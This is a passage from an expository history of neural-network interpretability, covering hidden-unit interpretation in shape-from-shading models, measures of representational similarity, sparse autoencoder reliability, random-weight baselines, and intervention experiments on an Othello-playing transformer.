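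The dispute later turned from the model to evidence about people. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson set out the predictions on which the two sides differ. If people have a rule and a separate memory for exceptions, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply in the same way whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule alone. A connectionist account predicts the opposite on each point. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won, but found that the model's central ideas had spread to many areas of language research.

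### Units that looked like edge detectors

Every unit in the past-tense network had a meaning by design, but hidden units don't, and neither do the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex. Because these cells respond best to bars and edges, researchers generally assumed that they detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, showed how this inference can fail. They trained a network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading, and its hidden units came to resemble these cells.

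Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, describe a network trained on 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces, lit from various directions. The images contained no edges for the network to detect. The 122 input units responded to light spots with dark surroundings, or the reverse, as cells in the retina do. They fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units.

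The outputs represented the surface's two principal curvatures, which are its greatest and least curvatures at a point. On a cylinder, for example, the greatest curvature is around the side and the least, which is zero, is along the length. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

Most of the hidden units had excitatory and inhibitory regions arranged at a particular angle, so a bar of light in the right place would activate them. A physiologist judging by their inputs would have called them edge or bar detectors, but their outgoing weights showed that they fell into different groups. Some units helped determine the direction of greatest curvature and had little to do with its size. Others indicated whether the surface was convex or concave, regardless of direction. A few, with circular receptive fields, distinguished the larger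 curvature from the smaller one.

Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, which describes what activates the unit. The projective field describes how the unit affects the rest of the network. Two units with the same receptive field can have different roles if they send their activity to different units.

The output units are an even clearer case, because the designers had decided that they would represent curvature. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars of light, the units responded most strongly to particular orientations and less when the bar was too long, as some cells in the visual cortex do. An experimenter who knew only those responses would have had no reason to guess that the units represented curvature.

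The result doesn't show that real cortical cells compute curvature. They could detect edges, help to recover shape from shading, or do both. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing real cells with curved surfaces to find out.

A projective field is also easiest to interpret near the output. Lehky and Sejnowski knew what each of the 24 output units meant, so they could interpret the weights to them. In the middle of a deep network, or in the brain, a unit sends its activity to other units whose roles are also unknown, so an analyst has to follow its effects through several more stages to reach anything with an agreed meaning.

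### Whether another network has the same features

Sejnowski and Lehky found the same three types of unit in many training runs, although the details varied and more units went unused in some runs than in others. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could match the overall arrangement of patterns across the three NETtalk networks, but not the individual units. Researchers can learn little about the task or about networks in general from an interpretation that describes only one set of weights, so they looked for ways to measure how much two networks have in common.

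In *Content and cluster analysis*, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) replaced the comparison of trees with a numerical measure. They gave two networks the same items, calculated the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of items within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units and no units that correspond. They found that networks trained to name colours arranged them similarly even when their inputs were coded differently. This is evidence against the worry that an arrangement comes only from how the designer coded the input.

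Hinton returned to the problem many years later with Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They recommended a measure called centred kernel alignment. Let X be a table of activities in one network, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and let Y be the table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

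‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if someone rotates all the patterns in one network, which mixes the units together but preserves the distances. In a test on ten image classifiers with the same design and different starting weights, the measure matched each layer to its counterpart in another network 99.3% of the time.

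Because rotation doesn't affect the measure, it can't show whether the networks have matching units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for such matches by comparing the activity of every unit in five small language models over 100 million pieces of text. The models differed in their random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of the units had a consistent counterpart in the other models. These units were often easy to interpret, so an analyst who publishes the clearest examples may be choosing from an unusual minority.

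Many researchers have responded by looking for features in patterns of activity rather than single units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the space of activities, and researchers label the entry by reading the texts that activate it.

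In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested how far the results depend on the tool. They trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data, and changed only the autoencoders' random starting weights. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% were shared. The network being studied didn't change, so the differences must have come from the method of reading it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's list of features is a useful way of dividing up the activity, not a complete inventory of the features that the model really uses. This doesn't make every feature arbitrary, but a feature that appears in several lists is a safer basis for a claim about the model.

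The overall arrangement seems more stable. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a text into a single vector. They learned to translate one model's vectors into another's without any text that both models had processed. This would be very hard if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

Agreement between networks doesn't prove that training produced the structure they share. Random connections tend to keep similar inputs close together, so even two untrained networks can resemble each other.

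### Reading an untrained network

A direct check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If the method finds the same structure before and after training, the structure can't be evidence of what the network learned. Von der Malsburg made this comparison in 1973, and Rosenberg's count of English spellings had a similar purpose.

Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the check to language models, whose current design is called the transformer, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity. They then used an automatic procedure to label the features and score how well the labels predicted when each feature would be active. The scores were similar for the trained and random models across layers and model sizes.

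A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still produces a different pattern for each word it receives. An autoencoder can pick out the pattern for "river" as a feature, and the label "the word river" will then predict that feature's activity very well. The label is correct, but all the structure it describes was in the text.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who uses these scores as evidence that a model has learned meaningful features, but it doesn't show that trained and random models have the same features. The scores measure how well a description fits a feature, so a feature that detects one word can score as high as one that detects an abstract idea in many different wordings. Researchers need a second measurement to distinguish these two kinds of feature, and they can use the random model to find what score to expect without learning.

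### Changing a pattern to test what it does

A network may also contain a pattern that it learned but doesn't use for the behaviour in question, like the distinction between relative clauses in Elman's network. Suppose a sentence-predicting network has two hidden units, A and B, which both equal 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. The output unit for a plural verb has a bias of −5, a weight of 10 from unit A and a weight of 0 from unit B.

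| | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with a plural subject | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a plural subject | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Output after setting this unit to 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

An analyst can't distinguish the two units by recording from them, however many sentences they try, because the units always have the same activity. Setting each unit to 0 in turn does distinguish them. In this small network, examining the outgoing weights would also have worked. In a network with many layers, a unit can affect the output by many routes, and it is usually easier to change its activity and run the rest of the network than to trace every route.

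Skeletonization had already tested units by removing them. Removing a unit shows whether the network needs it, but may not reveal what it represented, because many kinds of damage make performance worse. A stricter test is to replace one pattern with another and predict the new output. If a pattern means "plural subject", replacing the singular pattern with it should make the verb plural and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

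Kenneth Li and colleagues, including Bau, ran a test of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, written as the names of squares, without being given a picture of the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

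The researchers then asked whether the model kept track of the board. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. On a model with random weights the error was 26.2%, so most of the probes' success depended on what the model had learned. But this was still only a correlation, because the board might have been readable without influencing the next move.

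To test for influence, they chose a square in a given position and adjusted the model's activity until the probe classified that square differently, for example as white instead of black. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move among the top predictions and each legal move missing from them.

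| | Errors per position without the change | Errors per position with the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Boards that can't occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The boards that can't occur are especially good evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow. It must have calculated those moves from something close to the board the probe described.

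This experiment addresses several doubts. The input code didn't contain the board, the random model provides a baseline, and the changed predictions show that the model uses the pattern. The result still depends partly on the reader, because the probes had a hidden layer of their own. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activities, were wrong about 20% of the time, which at first suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form.

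Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model plays both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes work very well with those labels but fail with "black" and "white", because the same disc changes from "mine" to "theirs" at each turn and a linear probe can't reverse its reading on alternate moves. The model's activity was the same in both studies, but it looked complicated when researchers labelled the discs by colour.
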